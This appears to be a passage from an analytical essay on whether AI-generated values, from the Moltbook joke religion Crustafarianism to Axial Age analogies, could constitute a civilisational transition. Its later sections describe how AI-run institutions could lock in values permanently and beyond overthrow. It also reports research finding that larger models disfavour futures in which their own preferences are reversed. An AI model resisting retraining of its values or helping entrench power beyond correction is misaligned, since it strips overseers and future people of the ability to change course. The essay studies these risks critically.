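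The account that founded Crustafarianism posted irregularly. The site closed for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents. Crustafarianism's share of posts then fell from 0.51% to 0.18%, which Li takes as further evidence that the religion depended on people.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A person can tell an agent to post without writing the post, and interest in a joke religion might fade within days anyway. Li also gives conflicting accounts of which agents came back first after the restart, naming human-influenced agents in one place and agents running by themselves in another.

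According to Hybrid Horizons' *When the Parrots Built Their Own Church*, the blogger Scott Alexander spent hours checking posts and concluded instead that models had generated most of the site's content in response to one another, without line-by-line human direction. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes sermons and doctrinal disputes appearing within days, and suggests that prompts, interaction between agents or both could explain them. Most likely, a person started the religion and models wrote most of the text.

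Even if AI wrote every word, Crustafarianism has had little influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that Moltbook's agents never developed lasting shared references or leaders. Speculators traded two digital coins inspired by the religion, together worth more than $3 million at one point according to ForkLog, but there is little sign that anyone changed how they lived. The episode shows that AI makes doctrine very easy to produce. Attracting followers is much harder, though Korea Daily points out that people's trust in AI might draw some.

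### Old ideas in new combinations

A sceptic could say that AI will never found a new moral tradition because it only rearranges what people have written. Crustafarianism, with its prophets, scripture and promise of immortality, fits that description.

The Axial thinkers also rearranged older ideas, some of them from Egypt and Mesopotamia. If rearranging old material ruled out a new morality, the Axial Age would not count either. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that he passes on the old ways and does not invent. The Buddha kept the Indian ideas of rebirth and karma but taught that the moral weight of an act lies in the intention behind it. This teaching shifted attention from correct ritual to a person's state of mind, and it applied to every caste.

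Learning from human text does not stop AI from producing new ideas, as its mathematical proofs show. A computer can check a proof, but there is no similar check for moral principles, so AI could generate thousands of original ones without anyone knowing which were worth adopting. People would have to find out by arguing about them and living by them, as they did with the Axial teachings.

A better objection is that AI's values may all be alike. The Axial traditions disagreed about gods, the self and what people owe their families, so later generations had alternatives to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger. If most people get their moral advice from a few similar systems, there may be fewer different ideas to combine.

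### The case for a second Axial Age

Otto Scharmer, who works with governments and companies on social change, has a related fear in *We May Be Entering A Second Axial Age*. He thinks AI is creating an "epistemic monoculture", in which people treat the world only as a set of objects to analyse. He compares it to industrial farming, which raises yields for a while but exhausts the soil. He still sees signs of a new Axial Age, because climate change, war, mass migration and AI have together disrupted life as much as the events before the first one did. He expects people to respond by developing a stronger collective awareness through institutions such as citizens' assemblies and adult schools.

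His essay appeared in *Noema*, whose Fall 2026 issue had the theme "The Next Axial Age." The magazine's editor, Nathan Gardels, is more hopeful about AI. He thinks it could widen people's view much as writing did by letting them reflect on texts from beyond their own community. His main example is computer models of the climate, which show the Earth as a single system on which all life depends. He suggests people may come to regard the balance of that system as sacred. The Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026), the introduction to the issue, describes this as extending the Golden Rule to nature.

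Gardels and Scharmer both expect the new values to come from people. Gardels gives AI the role that writing had, and the values in texts such as the *Analects* came from the people who composed them. The issue's introduction warns that AI could reduce humanity to a bystander, and makes an active human role a condition of the new age. Even if these accounts are right, AI would not have generated the resulting value system.

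Their case is weak as history. Scharmer presents the first Axial Age as a response to the move from small hunter-gatherer bands to complex civilisations, but the first cities were more than two thousand years old by then. The Seshat findings also suggest there was no single Axial Age to repeat. Climate models are a poor example of what AI makes possible, because scientists built them from the laws of physics decades before chatbots existed. People have long known the models' main results without coming to worship the balance of nature.

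There is also little evidence that values are changing now. Scharmer says that people in the groups he leads increasingly ask what it means to be human, but people who join such groups are probably unusually interested in that question. Gardels, in *What Might The Next Axial Age Look Like?*, admits that current politics is moving the other way and replies that shifts in values arise in opposition to the existing order. That may be true, but then even widespread rejection of the new values would not count against his theory. Jaspers himself thought in 1949 that modern science was creating a need for another spiritual turning point, but that modern thought had nothing of comparable depth to offer.

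### Three views of why values might matter

There are three main views on whether a value system that AI produced and people adopted would help to make a civilisational transition.

On the first view, values are part of what a transition is, because the definition of a transition includes how a society understands itself, and values are at least part of that. A change of values is more plausibly a possible part of a transition than a required one. If it were required, we could not confirm that farming was a transition, since the first farmers left no record of their values.

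On the second view, values are a by-product of material change. *Noema*'s introduction explains the first Axial Age in much this way. Iron tools helped farming and cities grow but also made war more destructive, and people who had lost their old communities looked for new meaning. The theories that connect moralising religion with affluence or large states are similar. If they are right, an AI-written ethic would spread only where material conditions already favoured it. But by-products can have their own effects, as the plough's lasting influence on attitudes to women's work shows.

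The third view is that only persistence counts, whoever wrote the values. Its most developed form is the theory of value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) how advanced AI could make this possible. In the past, even the most rigid regimes changed as rulers died, successors disagreed about what the founders meant, and rebels or foreign armies overthrew them. AI could remove each of these causes:

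1. Computers can store many exact copies of a set of values, and correct any errors that appear in them.
2. They can also store the AI systems that understood those values at the start. When a later dispute arises, the institution can consult the original interpreters instead of guessing what they meant.
3. AI officials do not age. If one of them begins to behave differently, the institution can replace it with an earlier copy.
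4. If the institution also controls most of the world's economic and military power, nobody can overthrow it.

They concluded that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. It would first need to gain enough power to do so, either by agreement among the leading states or by force.

The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the worry that values could be locked in with *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares the present to molten glass that can still be shaped before it sets. His example is slavery, which nearly every large society once accepted and which might never have ended if a world government had locked in the values of 1700. In essays published in 2025, he argued that AI-run institutions are one of several developments that could make this century's choices last indefinitely.

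Current AI systems are far from locking in values. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that today's models do not have a single precise set of values to preserve. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to give lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences were reversed, which sounds like a step towards lock-in. However, values are not locked in while a developer can still retrain them, and the same researchers replaced a model's political preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly based on American census data. The greater danger may be a government that likes its model's values and forbids anyone to change them.

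Persistence alone cannot be enough either. If an institution preserved the values of 2026 for a million years, the values would not have changed. There would still be a transition in how people were governed, since no earlier society could prevent its descendants from changing their minds.

### Three imagined worlds

The three views can be tested on worlds where production and values do not change together.

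In the first world, AI and robots make nearly everything by 2060, and output has doubled every two years for two decades, but people still hold the values of 2026. In the second, farms, factories and offices work as they do today, but most people have adopted an ethic that an AI system wrote. It teaches that they owe as much to strangers as to their own children, and they have rewritten their laws on tax and inheritance to match. In the third, both changes have happened.

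| Is it a transition if... | Values are one part | Values are a by-product | Only lasting values count |
|---|---|---|---|
| only production changes | yes | yes | no |
| only values change | yes | no | yes, if they last |
| both change | yes | yes | yes, if the values last |

The third view gives the wrong answer for the first world. Almost nobody there would need to work for a living, and that would be at least as large a change as the move from farm to factory, whatever people believed. The by-product view usefully predicts that this world would not stay as described. Ideas about hard work, merit and what people deserve make sense partly because most adults need a job. If most adults no longer needed one, those ideas would probably weaken, though it might take generations.

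The second world is harder to classify. A visitor from 2026 would recognise its farms and factories but not its families or courts. If that lasted for centuries, it would be odd to deny that civilisation had changed just because people still made steel in the same way. Someone who thinks values are a by-product of material conditions could reply that such an ethic would never spread without a material cause, especially since parents love their own children. That is a reasonable prediction, but it does not show what we should call the change if it did happen. The case for a change of civilisation would be much weaker if people professed the ethic without living by it, as many Christian slaveholders professed that all souls were equal before God.

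On all three views, the third world can count as a transition, and the same would be true if human philosophers had written the ethic. Who wrote it could still matter a great deal for what happened next, because the author of a value system may also control how people interpret and revise it. If AI wrote an ethic but people taught it, argued about it and amended it, its later history might be much like that of any other religion. If AI also taught it, judged disputes about it and enforced it, people might be unable to change it even if most of them wanted to. That would be a transition in how people are governed, even if the ethic were taken entirely from Confucius.
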